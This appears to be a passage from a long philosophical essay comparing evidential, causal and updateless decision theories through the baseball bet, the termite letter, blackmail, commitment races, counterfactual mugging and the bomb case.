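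Part of the objection still holds, since it is odd for Mary to think she is free to back either team when she has just heard that she will lose whichever she backs. But the same oddity arises in Newcomb's problem if the predictor is perfect. A friend who had looked inside the opaque box could tell the chooser that the million was there, and she could then take both boxes. Evidentialists who reject the baseball bet for this reason would have to explain why they don't also reject Newcomb's problem.

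Price may be willing to treat the two cases alike. Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, use Dummett to argue that Newcomb's problem creates a dilemma for causal theorists. If declining the $1,000 caused the predictor to have put the million in the box, CDT would also recommend one-boxing. If Mary's bet similarly caused the result, CDT would, like EDT, recommend backing the Red Sox. EDT could then no longer be faulted for doing worse than CDT, but both would lose 70 cents a game.

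### What an oracle's word covers

In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow argues that a family of problems like Mary's poses no new difficulty for CDT. He defines foreknowledge as knowledge of future events that is caused by those events. An oracle with foreknowledge sees what will happen much as the rest of us remember what has happened.

In his example, Santa has left one gift for you and one for your sister. One contains a popular toy and the other a lump of coal. You have a sticker to put on either gift, and the oracle tells you that the one you put it on contains the toy. EDT therefore recommends putting the sticker on your own gift. Gallow thinks causal theorists should say it doesn't matter where the sticker goes, because it can't change what is in the gifts. Placing the sticker gives you control over what it is reasonable for you to believe about the toy, which he thinks people confuse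 with control over where the toy is.

As a test, he suggests looking at the choice from the point of view of someone better informed. Suppose your sister offers $90 to put the sticker on her gift, and you can see inside both boxes. Whichever contains the toy, you can see that she would be wasting $90. For a bet, the informed person's advice depends on the result. A friend who knew that the Yankees were going to win would want Mary to back the Yankees, and one who knew that the Red Sox were going to win would want her to back them. Neither would care what the predictor had said. (An evidentialist will answer, as the homeowner did, that she has no such friend and has to use the evidence she has.)

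Gallow agrees that people shouldn't ignore oracles. He describes a bet on a fair coin that wins $100 on heads and loses $50 on tails, and an oracle who says that the coin will land tails. A causal theory that still uses a 50 per cent chance of heads values this bet at $25 and recommends it, which he agrees is terrible advice. He would hold fixed whatever doesn't depend on the choice, which here includes the coin landing tails. If Mary's predictor had said "the Yankees will win", everyone would tell her to use the information. But the prediction she hears combines a fact she can't influence with a choice she hasn't yet made.

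Some causal theorists want to go further towards EDT. Christopher Hitchcock proposed in 2016 that an agent should first suppose that she performs an act, letting only its effects change, and then take the oracle's statement into account. On this theory, you should put the sticker on your own gift. In Mary's case, a follower of Hitchcock would bet on the Red Sox after either announcement and, like the evidentialist, lose 70 cents a game. According to Gallow, Price thinks that placing the sticker on your gift causes Santa to have given you the toy. This fits the modest subjectivism about causation that Price defends in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2011).

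Leong argues instead that the announcement only has to be true of the bet Mary actually places, because the oracle knows which one that will be. Suppose she hears that she will win, backs the Yankees and wins. If she had backed the Red Sox, she would have lost, and the oracle would not have told her she would win. Leong concludes that EDT and CDT both go wrong by assuming that the announcement would be true whichever bet she placed.

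The point about what would have happened seems right, and Gallow reasons similarly about the sticker. But it doesn't count against CDT as Arntzenius applies it, because his causal agent uses 0.9 for both bets and never assumes that a bet on the Red Sox would win. It doesn't refute EDT either, because an evidential agent considers how likely she is to have won if she does in fact back the Red Sox after hearing good news, not what would have happened. With a perfect predictor, that probability is 100 per cent. As a commenter on Leong's essay pointed out, she doesn't yet know which act she will perform, so she can suppose without contradiction, for each act in turn, that she performs it and that the prediction is true.

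### Which games should count?

The other objection that Ahmed and Price raise is that Arntzenius calculates average returns over the wrong population of acts. One can see why the population matters by separating the games according to what the bettor hears. Take one person who backs the Yankees for 100 games and another who backs the Red Sox for 100 games, with the Yankees winning 90 games in each series:

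| | After "you will win" | After "you will lose" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always backs the Yankees | 90 games at +$1 | 10 games at −$2 | +$70 |
| Always backs the Red Sox | 10 games at +$2 | 90 games at −$1 | −$70 |

In each of the two middle columns, the Red Sox bettor does $1 better per game, but the total favours the Yankees bettor. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Mary always knows which column she is in when she chooses, so an evidentialist can say that the total combines two different decisions, and that EDT gives the better advice in both.

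Ahmed developed this defence in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). According to Schwarz's *Why ain'cha rich?*, Ahmed holds that what is foreseeable depends on the evidence the agent has when she chooses. After Mary has heard that she will win, she can foresee $2 from the Red Sox and only $1 from the Yankees, so EDT does not recommend the foreseeably worse bet. In Newcomb's problem, the chooser hasn't seen inside the opaque box, and her evidence favours taking only that box. Ahmed can therefore keep the argument from riches against CDT while denying that the baseball bet turns it against EDT.

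Schwarz accepts that EDT never recommends a foreseeably worse act in this sense, but objects that the sense was chosen to suit EDT. Ahmed judges a decision rule by the expected payoff of its advice at the time of choice, using ordinary conditional probabilities. This amounts to judging the rule by whether it agrees with EDT, so an argument for EDT that relies on this standard assumes its own conclusion. The original argument seemed stronger because it appealed to an observable fact, that one-boxers end up rich, but Mary's losses over the season are also observable.

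Suppose a host offers a five-star menu to guests who have endorsed CDT, and a choice of rotten rat meat or stale bread to those who have endorsed EDT. The causal theorists eat better, but this does not vindicate CDT, because the two groups never had the same choice. So before comparing averages, we have to decide when two people face the same choice. Schwarz thinks they do only if everything relevant outside their control is the same. In Newcomb's problem this means comparing people whose opaque boxes have the same contents, and then two-boxers always get $1,000 more than one-boxers. Ahmed objects in a footnote that there is no neutral reason for choosing that grouping. Schwarz agrees, but replies that Ahmed and the supporters of functional decision theory have no neutral reason for their groupings either.

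Schwarz's claim that arguments of this kind *always* beg the question may sound too strong, but it holds up well across the cases so far. One can group the choosers in three ways and see who does best on average:

| Whom to compare | Newcomb's problem | Baseball bet | Letter case | Theory that agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with the same evidence when they choose | One box | Red Sox | Pay | EDT |
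| People in the same circumstances outside their control | Both boxes | Yankees | Refuse | CDT |
| Everyone the predictor deals with | One box | Yankees | Refuse | Policy EDT |

(Whichever team is going to win, its bettors do better, so the CDT entry for the baseball bet weights the two results by their probabilities, using Arntzenius's 0.9.) In each row, people who follow the theory named at the end do best. The averages can't settle which theory is right until people agree on the grouping, and by then they would have little need for the averages.

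Weatherson's conclusion is narrower but worse for EDT. He constructs his own game, in which EDT predictably does worse than some versions of CDT, and argues that evidentialists therefore can't coherently use the argument from riches. He says the argument is really about which theory it would have been best to adopt at the outset, and neither EDT nor CDT ranks an agent's current options on that basis. He leaves open whether proponents of theories like functional decision theory, which do judge choices partly from an earlier standpoint, can use the argument.

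### Two defences that give opposite advice

Ahmed and Price disagree with those who appeal to advance commitment about what Mary should do, though both sides are answering the charge that evidential agents predictably lose money, and both answers depend on the moment from which one judges a choice. Someone who appeals to commitment accepts that the season's total is the right measure and says that Mary should have arranged to back the Yankees. Before an announcement, ordinary EDT would have her pay up to $1.40 to bind herself to the Yankees for that game, or up to the same amount for earplugs, since without the announcement she backs the Yankees anyway. On Ahmed and Price's evidence-relative standard, there is no mistake to correct, because once she has heard the announcement, backing the Red Sox is the right choice and the season's total is irrelevant.

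Mary ends the season $70 down. She explains that each time she heard she would lose, she kept her loss as small as possible, so it was hardly her fault that she got so much bad news. This is awkward for her, because two-boxers say almost the same about their empty boxes. She can reply that she knew her situation when she chose and they didn't, but evidentialists and causalists have been arguing all along about whether that difference matters.

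The evidence-relative standard supports paying in the letter case, because it counts only people who hold a letter, and among them the payers do better. Leaving people out is easier to justify in this case than leaving out games is in Mary's. Most of the homeowners who would refuse never get a letter and so never make the choice, whereas Mary heard an announcement and placed a bet in every game of her season.

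The charge of incoherence does not help an evidentialist who would rather refuse, because the letter-writer can stay silent. Mary's predictor has to say something before every game, and some plans would make any prediction false. Even a homeowner who planned to call in an inspector and pay only if he found termites would cause the letter-writer no such difficulty. She would pay if there were termites and refuse if there were none, so the letter's condition would never hold and the letter would never come.

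An evidentialist therefore can't use Ahmed's standard to defend Mary's bets and then refuse to pay the letter-writer because refusing was the better policy beforehand. If the total over everyone counts in the letter case, it also counts in the baseball bet, and Mary should back the Yankees even after hearing from the predictor. If only people with the same evidence count, Arntzenius's example doesn't count against EDT, but the homeowner should pay the letter-writer.

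## Binding oneself before the letter arrives

If a homeowner who follows EDT knows that she would pay the predictor on getting its letter, and wishes she wouldn't, she can try to stop herself before any letter comes. Suppose she has heard the rumour about termites, and her bank offers to block all payments from her to the predictor, permanently and without exceptions. She can use ordinary EDT to work out how much the block is worth, because accepting it is an act like any other.

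With a 1 per cent chance of termites and forecasts that are right 99 per cent of the time, a payer expects to lose $980.20 more than a refuser. The block makes her a refuser, so she should pay the bank at most that much for it. If the predictor never erred, the block would be worth $990, because without it she would get the letter and pay $1,000 in the 99 per cent of cases where she has no termites.

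This assumes that she knows what she would do. If she thinks it only 50 per cent likely that she would pay, the block is worth $490.10 to her, and if she is wrongly convinced that she would refuse, she won't buy it at all. She also has to expect the letter. If she thinks there is one chance in a thousand that anyone will ever try this on her, the block is worth 98 cents. It is worth far more if the predictor demands more. An evidential agent with the letter would pay a demand of almost $499,900, and if she expects a demand of that size, she should give the bank up to about $490,000 for the block.

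The block works even if the predictor doesn't know about it. The chance of termites is 1 per cent either way, and someone who can't pay can lose money only through termites. If the predictor overlooks the block and writes to her because it thinks she is likely to pay, she can't pay and keeps her $1,000.

But the block has to be permanent. Suppose that instead of blocking payments, she signs a contract to forfeit money if she ever pays the predictor. Once she has the letter, her expected loss is $500,000 if she refuses and $1,102 plus the forfeit if she pays. She will therefore pay unless the forfeit is more than about $498,900, nearly 500 times the demand. A $100,000 forfeit would be worse than no contract, because she would lose $101,000 whenever the letter came.

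### An hour too late

Now suppose the bank offers the block after she has opened the letter. The predictor took this offer into account when forecasting how she would respond to the letter. She has the letter whether she accepts the block and refuses to pay or declines it and pays.

| When the bank makes its offer | Expected loss with the block | Expected loss without it | What the block is worth to her |
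|---|---|---|---|
| Before any letter | $10,000 | $10,980.20 | $980.20 |
| After she has read the letter | $500,000 | $1,102 | −$498,898 |

In both rows, the block stops her from paying the predictor. But after the letter arrives, accepting the block becomes very bad news, so an evidential agent should pay the bank almost $499,000 to leave her account alone.

In the original case, she would probably have no time to prepare. She hears the rumour first, but she learns of the predictor's scheme only from the letter, and by then she no longer wants to guard against it. A commitment that covers only one named predictor is therefore not much use. She would need a more general one, made before she knew of any particular threat. Schwarz reports that in 2011 the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn endorsed a version of this for Newcomb's problem, on which we should all bind ourselves now to taking one box,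 even if we have no reason to expect ever to be offered the boxes.

### Son of EDT

In the comments on Oesterheld's essay *Naturalized induction*, one reader called the letter case a much better objection to EDT than the smoking lesion. Another replied that an evidential agent does not pay if she can commit herself beforehand, so the case might count against ordinary EDT but not against the updateless kind. The response was that this shows EDT is "unstable under self modification, just as CDT is". Oesterheld had already made a similar defence in the essay, and thinks it leaves little to argue about.

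His name for what an evidential agent would turn herself into is "son of EDT". We can describe it using the formula for the value of a policy. Let t be the moment when she changes, and P_t her probabilities at that moment, including everything she has learned so far. From then on she follows the policy π that maximises

V_t(π) = Σ_w P_t(w | π) · u(w)

and does whatever it prescribes for the things she observes. People describe such an agent as ignoring evidence that arrives after t, which is slightly misleading. She still takes an umbrella when the forecast is rain, because the best policy at t tells her to. What she no longer does is use new evidence to re-evaluate the policy.

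She does keep everything she knew at t, and this can have odd results. Suppose a homeowner changes herself at nine o'clock. If the letter about termites comes at ten, she refuses to pay, because refusing was part of the best policy at nine. If it came at eight, she pays, because P_t already includes the letter, and given the letter, the best policy is to pay. If she then gets another letter at eleven, on the same terms but about a separate rumour of dry rot, she refuses to pay that one. The only relevant difference between the two letters is that the first came before she changed herself and the second came after.

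A causal agent who can rewrite herself also has a cut-off, but in a different place. Soares and Fallenstein show this with "retro blackmail", a variant of their story about the trading system and the computer virus. In this version, the researcher has the system's original source code. The system learns of the researcher's plan and has a chance to rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The virus will cost each of them $150 million unless the system pays the researcher $100 million, and the researcher releases it only if confident of being paid.

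The system would benefit from rewriting itself so that it never pays, but a causal system declines to do so. It reasons that the researcher's forecast depends on its old code, so nothing it does now can change that forecast. If the virus is coming anyway, being unable to pay would only make things worse. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that the system might even pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

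They add that EDT is unstable "for similar reasons". It is, but it does better than CDT in this example. Before the virus is released, an evidential system treats rewriting itself as strong evidence that the researcher foresaw the rewrite and will leave the system alone. It expects to lose nothing if it rewrites itself and $100 million if it doesn't, so it rewrites itself. It misses the chance to protect itself this way only if it first learns that the virus has been released.

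### Is it a fault in a theory to recommend its own replacement?

Yudkowsky and Soares think that the correct decision theory should endorse its own use. They object that CDT advises people to stop following it as soon as they can. Exposing its own flaws may count in the theory's favour, but they don't consider such a theory a strong candidate for the correct account of rational choice. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the causal theorists Burgess and Joyce accept this consequence and hold that it can be rational to be inconsistent over time in this way. Evidentialists could also accept that their theory has this consequence.

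The demand for self-endorsement is too strong as a general principle. A host who serves better food to causal theorists gives evidentialists a reason to convert, but that has no bearing on which theory is correct. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that such cases prove nothing, and confine their claims to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. The letter case is fair by this standard, so the evidentialist can't dismiss it in the same way. The predictor considers only whether the homeowner would pay, regardless of which theory leads her to do it.

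The homeowner might reply, correctly, that it isn't inconsistent to want different things on different evidence. But Arntzenius's complaint about Mary, that a person should trust her better-informed future self, applies here too. Someone who puts her alarm clock across the bedroom has a reason not to trust her future self, because she expects to be half asleep when it rings. The homeowner expects to have a clear head, the same values as now, and more evidence, yet she is still prepared to spend $980 to stop her future self from deciding.

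I therefore think the rejoinder in the comments is basically right, though easy to overstate. It answers the complaint that evidential agents will always keep paying letter-writers, since those with enough warning and a suitable device can bind themselves not to. But EDT still gives the same advice to a person who is already holding the letter, so binding doesn't answer the complaint that this advice is bad. EDT and CDT are also equally in need of a device in only some problems. A causal agent refuses the letter-writer without one, but she would have to bind herself in Newcomb's problem, where an evidential agent would not.

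### A threat that payment would stop

Both agents need a commitment device when the threat is real. Yudkowsky and Soares adapt the virus story into what they call "mechanical blackmail". A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that, once started, will publish the information within a day and do $1,000,000 of damage to each of them. The only way to stop it is for the victim to send her $1,000. Since she doesn't want to be ruined, she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and she predicts perfectly.

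Suppose the program is running. A causal agent compares the effects of her options and sees that she loses $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she doesn't. An evidential agent gets the same figures by asking what she should expect given each act. (A perfect predictor never threatens anyone who would refuse, so the evidential agent can't assign a value to refusing unless she allows some tiny chance of error.) Both agents pay. Unlike the homeowner's payment, this one prevents a larger loss, and many philosophers see nothing wrong with making it. Schwarz, criticising functional decision theory, imagines that you could escape ruin by giving a blackmailer one dollar. "Of course you should pay!" he writes, and he calls the theory's advice to refuse insane.

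However, the blackmailer chose her victim because she foresaw this reasoning. Before she acts, both agents can work out that they will lose $1,000 if they are able to pay her and nothing if they are not. Both should therefore be willing to spend up to $1,000 on a device that prevents them from paying her. The causal agent has to install it before the blackmailer makes her prediction, as in retro blackmail, while the evidential agent can wait until just before finding out whether the program is running.

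What happens if the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes? Let e be the chance that she takes someone who is bound to refuse for someone who will pay, and suppose that she always threatens people who really would pay. Then binding is worth

$1,000 − e × $1,000,000

| Chance of mistaking a refuser for a payer | Expected loss if bound | What binding is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| 0.09% | $900 | $100 |
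| 0.11% | $1,100 | −$100 |
| 1% | $10,000 | −$9,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares use the 0.09 per cent figure to show that their theory still recommends refusing when the blackmailer is slightly unreliable. They then say that it recommends paying at an error rate of 0.011 per cent, but a refuser would expect to lose only $110 at that rate, so they presumably meant 0.11 per cent. The bottom row uses the predictor's error rate from the worked version of the letter case. Binding oneself at that rate was well worth it with the letter-writer but would be a serious mistake with this blackmailer.

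The difference is that a refuser can ignore the letter she gets if the letter-writer wrongly expects her to pay, but she is ruined if the blackmailer makes the same mistake.

### When binding fails

For the same reason, a victim who secretly installs her device does nothing to prevent the threat and makes herself unable to respond to it. Even if she announces the device, the blackmailer may not hear or may not believe her, since anyone can claim to be bound. On these figures, unless she is more than 99.9 per cent sure that the blackmailer will know about the device, she does better to stay free and pay.

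Binding also fails if the blackmailer has already bound herself. So far she has threatened only people she expects to pay, but she could arrange for the program to run regardless of what she predicts.

| | Victim bound to refuse | Victim free to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmailer bound to make the threat | Each loses $1,000,000 | Victim pays $1,000 |
| Blackmailer threatens only those she expects to pay | No threat | Victim pays $1,000 |

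If the victim finds out in time that the blackmailer is bound, she should not use her own device, because it would now cost her $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. If the blackmailer finds out first that the victim is bound, she should leave the victim alone. Each therefore wants to commit first and make sure the other knows. If both commit without knowing that the other has, both are ruined.

EDT gives the victim slightly more opportunity to bind herself than CDT does. As long as she doesn't know what the blackmailer has done, she can treat her own binding as evidence that the blackmailer foresaw it and held back. A victim who follows CDT can't reason this way about something that has already happened. But once the EDT victim learns that the blackmailer is bound, binding herself can no longer be evidence that the blackmailer held back, so she pays. Here, too, she would have been better off not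 knowing, or settling what to do before she knew.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019) discusses this situation in general terms in *The "Commitment Races" problem*. He describes agents who choose entirely on the basis of expected consequences and don't care how their options came about, even if someone set out to exploit them. Such agents give in to anyone who has already committed, so each of them wants to commit as soon as possible. Kokotajlo warns that committing too soon can be disastrous, and that this might happen when people build highly general AI and let it modify itself. An ordinary evidential agent fits his description of these agents well. She pays the blackmailer because paying is the best option left, and it makes no difference to her that the blackmailer engineered the situation.

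Son of EDT has already decided to act on the best policy from an earlier standpoint, so finding out that someone else has committed doesn't weaken her position. She therefore may not need to race to commit first against an ordinary opponent, but this doesn't help when two such agents meet. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* compares their situation to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Each agent refuses to let what she learns about the other's demand affect her own, because that would weaken her bargaining position. So they are in effect choosing at the same time and in ignorance of each other, and the more each expected the other to swerve, the more reason she has to drive straight on. If they started with different expectations, nothing prevents a crash.

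One suggestion is that everyone should commit to a fair division and punish unfair demands in proportion to how unfair they are. According to the same essay, this solves the problem only if practically everyone does it. Someone who thinks most people will give in to a fixed demand still has a reason to fix a bigger one, and to do it without looking at what others have committed to.

Another suggestion comes from *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). It proposes that an agent avoid simulating its opponent until it has made its own commitment, so that the opponent's stubbornness can't influence it. By April 2025 the writer had found a potentially fatal flaw in this argument, and now hopes only that the proposal will keep a small overlap between two agents' demands from escalating into disaster.

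Martín Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that no clever design will remove a basic trade-off. An agent who ignores a piece of evidence can't be pressured with it, but she can't learn from it either. Soto agrees that being updateless is exactly right for someone who only wants to do as well as possible according to her starting probabilities. But he expects updateless agents to do worse on average in complicated environments, because they can get stuck with bad starting probabilities and fail to coordinate with one another.

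Suppose the victim initially believes there is a 0.05 per cent chance that the blackmailer will mistake a refuser for a payer. Binding then seems worth $500, so she binds herself at once. In fact the blackmailer is careless and the chance is 1 per cent, which the victim could have learned by spending an afternoon reading the blackmailer's record. Her expected loss is now $10,000. If she had read the record first, at worst the threat would have arrived while she was reading, and she would have paid $1,000.

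The victim could bind herself to refuse unless she finds out that the blackmailer makes mistakes more than 0.1 per cent of the time. But a blackmailer who knew this would have a strong reason to get a reputation for carelessness. She loses $1,000,000 whenever she threatens someone who won't pay, so she would do better to invent mistakes than to make them. The victim could guard against this by refusing to look at the blackmailer's record, but then she would have no protection against one who really was careless.

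## Acting on a commitment one never made

Someone who opens the termite letter with no block on her account can still refuse to pay. Under ordinary EDT she should pay, but under policy EDT she follows the policy that was best before the letter came, which was to refuse. This holds even if she had never thought about predictors before she opened the letter.

She can accept that the letter came, believe that she now has a 50 per cent chance of termites, and call an exterminator, because the best policy for people with letters includes calling one. Her decision also doesn't depend on when the letter arrives, whereas the homeowner who changed herself at nine o'clock still paid in response to the letter that had come at eight.

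### Dai's algorithm

Wei Dai, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, proposed the best-known theory of this kind in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai imagines an AI that knows its own program S and receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sense data. To choose an output Y, it considers a list of programs that might describe the world and works out how each would run if S returned Y on input X. This assumption about S applies wherever a program runs S or something logically equivalent to it, so it covers a predictor's model of the AI as well as the AI itself.

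The AI never discards the programs that X rules out. If a program never gives S the input X, and nothing in it depends on how S would respond to X, it adds the same amount to the value of every output and so doesn't affect the AI's choice. This is why the AI usually behaves as if it had updated in the ordinary way. In one of Dai's examples, it has to state the probability that the next ball drawn from an urn of five red and five white balls will be red. To get the best average score, it should say one half at first and four ninths after seeing one red ball drawn, as an ordinary Bayesian would.

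Dai's first version chooses an output only for the input that has arrived. This can go wrong if two of the agent's possible selves, who see different things, have to press different buttons to win a prize, since neither can settle who presses which by considering her own act alone. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a later version that chooses a whole map f from inputs to outputs:

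EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

Here E is a possible history of the world, U(E) is its utility, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the algorithm implements f. The algorithm finds the best map before it reads any input, then returns the output that map assigns to X.

In the comments on Oesterheld's essay about naturalized induction, Dai explained that he had intended the theory as a variant of EDT in which the "action" is the fact that this source code implements this policy. He added that people at MIRI mostly preferred a causal variant, but that he would keep the simpler evidential one until someone showed it wasn't good enough.

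### Meacham's case against the Binding Principle

Meacham arrived at a similar rule by asking when the inability to bind oneself excuses a decision theory. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne had described a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve faster and faster, so that he finishes in two minutes. Each piece gives her utility equal to its share of the apple, but if she accepts infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses ten units. She gains by taking any given piece, whatever she does about the others. So she takes them all and ends up nine units worse off than if she had refused every piece. If she had been able to bind herself to stop after the first hundred, she would have had nearly all of the apple and avoided expulsion.

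Under the Binding Principle, results like this don't count against a theory, because they arise only for agents who can't bind themselves. As Meacham points out, the principle would also protect evidential decision theory from objections based on taking both transparent boxes and on Mary's losses from betting on baseball. It would help causal theorists less, because a causal agent never sees a reason to bind herself to one box if Newcomb's predictor made the forecast before she was born.

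Meacham nevertheless rejects the principle, comparing it to an excuse that people have offered for CDT. The traveller who is trying to avoid Death would have an even chance of surviving if he could choose his city with a coin that Death can't predict. But if he has no such coin, we can't defend CDT by saying that it would have served him well if he had one. Meacham thinks we likewise can't defend a theory by saying that it would have done well if the agent could have bound himself. He does accept a weaker principle, that we shouldn't blame a theory for a bad result if *no* theory could avoid it without binding. This doesn't help EDT, because he can describe a theory that avoids the bad results without binding.

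He calls it cohesive decision theory. A comprehensive strategy s assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face, where a decision problem consists of her current beliefs, her values and her options. Its value is

CoEU(s) = Σ_w P_i(w : s) · u_i(w)

where P_i and u_i are her initial probabilities and utilities. The colon stands for whichever kind of supposition one prefers. With ordinary conditional probability the result is policy EDT, and with imaging it is a causal theory of policies. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, develops another causal version. It also refuses to condition on certain observations, and Barnett counts this as a virtue when an agent has to give assurances that others can rely on. One can therefore refuse to re-evaluate a policy in the light of new evidence without being an evidentialist.

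Meacham admits that his rule has odd results of its own. He describes an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of the local bar but expects that she would start drinking if she went. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so under cohesive decision theory she should go. One could restrict the strategies to those she would actually carry out, but would then have to explain why her weakness for drink should be taken as given while an evidential homeowner's readiness to pay letter-writers should be corrected.

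### What "I would refuse if the letter came" means

Policy EDT requires the agent to condition on what she would do if she saw something she may never see. Ordinary conditional probability deals with events, such as her getting a letter and paying. It isn't obvious how to condition on "if I get a letter, I pay".

Scott Garrabrant has proposed a way to do it one observation at a time. The agent starts with her prior P and looks for the distribution Q closest to P that makes act a certain given observation o, so that Q(a | o) = 1. The usual measure of closeness, Kullback–Leibler divergence, depends on the order in which the two distributions are compared, so there is more than one answer. Suppose there are two possible observations and two acts, and each of the four combinations has a probability of one quarter. One method rules out the combination of o with the other act, which leaves the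 remaining three with a third each and lowers the probability of o from one half to one third. The method Garrabrant prefers keeps the probability of o at one half and assigns all of it to the combination of o and a. He thinks it natural that her choice of response to an observation should not change how likely the observation is.

We can test these methods on the letter case. Suppose the predictor is never wrong, the chance of termites is 1 per cent, and the homeowner thinks beforehand that she is as likely to be a payer as a refuser.

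| What she conditions on | Expected loss if "pay" | Expected loss if "refuse" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conditional, by ruling out the cases that break it | $5,523 | $19,802 | Pay |
| The conditional, keeping the letter's probability fixed | $5,500 | $505,000 | Pay |
| Her having the policy | $10,990 | $10,000 | Refuse |

The method in the top row goes wrong because "if I get a letter, I pay" is true of everyone who gets no letter, including all the refusers with clean houses. Garrabrant's preferred method always agrees with ordinary EDT when there is only one agent to consider. Her expected utility under Q is

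P(o) · E[u | o, a] + (terms that do not depend on a)

so the best act is the one she would have chosen after updating on o. Garrabrant noticed the difficulty in connection with the transparent boxes, where an agent who can't affect the probability of seeing the million has no reason to leave the $1,000. He suggests treating the agent in the room and the agent in the predictor's head as two instances, and conditioning on what both do at once. This gives the right answer here too, since fixing how the predictor's model responds also fixes when the letter comes. But he finds it unsatisfying, because the agent has to know beforehand where all the copies of her are.

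So policy EDT requires a fact about what the agent's policy is that holds whether or not the letter arrives. Demski's causal graph included such a fact as the variable A′. In the story, the predictor can read this fact, so anyone who accepts the story already accepts that it exists.

### Policies with probability zero

A further problem arises if the agent already knows what she will do. P₀(w | π) is a fraction with the probability of the policy in its denominator, so it is undefined if she is certain that she won't have the policy.

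Researchers study this with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and she is certain that she will take the five. Since taking the ten has probability zero, nothing determines what she should expect if she takes it. If her calculation returns $0 for the ten, she takes the five, as she was certain she would, and never finds out that the $0 was wrong.

The simplest remedy is random exploration. If she takes each option at least once in a million times, the ten has a positive probability and its conditional value is $10. But this tells her what happens when she does something by accident. Suppose, in the transparent-box case, that the predictor forecasts her usual policy with 99 per cent accuracy and ignores her slips. If she usually leaves the $1,000, she expects $990,010. If she slips into the policy of taking everything, the predictor still expects her to leave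 the $1,000, so she gets 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000. The accidental policy looks $990 better, but if she adopted it for good, her expected payoff would fall to $11,000. (The letter case doesn't have this problem. Someone who never pays loses money only through termites, however she came to be someone who never pays.)

A more elaborate proposal gives the agent an idealised black box that returns conditional probabilities. These must be the limits of the values it would return if every option had some positive probability and those probabilities shrank towards zero. The agent then never slips, but her beliefs about the $10 note are the ones she would have if she slipped extremely rarely, and she provably takes it. This resembles "trembling hand" equilibrium in game theory, in which each player allows for a tiny chance that the others make mistakes.

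It works well for a choice between two options but can fail when the agent makes a series of choices. Suppose she first chooses between getting nothing and going on to a second choice, where she can take a utility of 1/2 or 1. She may keep taking 1/2 if, in the rare cases where she slips, she is more likely to have stopped at the first stage when she would have taken 1 at the second. Taking 1 then looks like evidence that she never gets to the second stage. The slips determine her choice even though their probability is zero in the limit.

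### Paying after tails

Both difficulties are technical, and someone may yet solve them. Critics object more to what policy EDT recommends when everything is well defined.

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Vladimir Nesov (2009) describes an honest predictor called Omega, who has tossed a fair coin. It landed tails, and Omega asks you for $100. Omega explains that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay after tails. You learned of this only after the toss, so you had no chance to commit to paying beforehand.

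Before the toss, the policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and refusing was worth nothing. Policy EDT therefore recommends paying. Paying remains the better policy as long as Omega's forecasts are right more than 50.5 per cent of the time. But given that the coin landed tails, paying costs $100 and is not evidence of anything good. According to the LessWrong wiki's *Updateless Decision Theory*, agents who follow EDT or CDT refuse to pay when they face the problem, though they would see the value of agreeing beforehand.

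Paying Omega is harder to accept than leaving $1,000 in a transparent box, because the payer gets nothing in return, whereas someone who leaves the $1,000 still gets a million.

One of Nesov's readers defends paying by imagining the opposite outcome. Suppose Omega tells you that the coin landed heads and that you would have had $10,000 if you had been someone who pays after tails. You would wish you had been that sort of person. Another reader replies that the coin actually landed tails and there will be no second toss. Both are right, but the wish only supports the undisputed point that, before the toss, it was good to be someone who pays.

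A third reader gives a more ordinary version of the case. A company comes to your house selling the last two tickets in a lottery, one of which will win $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you for $100, and it loses. Most people would pay Bob back. But as others pointed out, you have to go on living next to Bob and want him to do the same again, whereas Omega will never return.

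In a symmetrical version, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 to anyone who would have paid had it landed the other way. People who pay always end up $9,900 richer, and people who refuse get nothing. An ordinary evidential agent would pay, because the two situations are so alike that paying after tails is strong evidence that she would have paid after heads, and so that she will receive the $10,000. The case therefore counts against CDT, but it gives an evidentialist no reason to stop updating and adopt policy EDT.

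### Boxes and bombs

When the boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million, policy EDT requires her to leave the $1,000 behind. Schwarz holds in *On Functional Decision Theory* that taking both boxes is rational here, even though most people who do so get only $1,000 and almost everyone who irrationally takes one box gets a million.

The advice looks worse in a slightly different version of the problem, which Meacham discusses. Suppose someone would take one box on seeing the million and both on seeing the first box empty. Either forecast would then come true, and in this version the predictor responds by leaving the box empty. The best policy is therefore to take only the first box *whatever one sees*. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, this policy has an expected value of $990,000. But one time in a hundred, an agent who follows it finds the first box empty and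 still has to leave the $1,000 behind, so she gets nothing.

In a later variant of William MacAskill's Bomb case, a person has to take one of two boxes, Left or Right. If she takes Right, a glitter bomb goes off and she will spend hours cleaning her living room. A predictor, now long dead, put a real bomb in Left if it predicted she would take Right on seeing a bomb there, and otherwise left the box empty. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times. She looks into Left and sees the bomb, which will burn her to death if she takes that box. She is the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever learn what she did or make another prediction about her.

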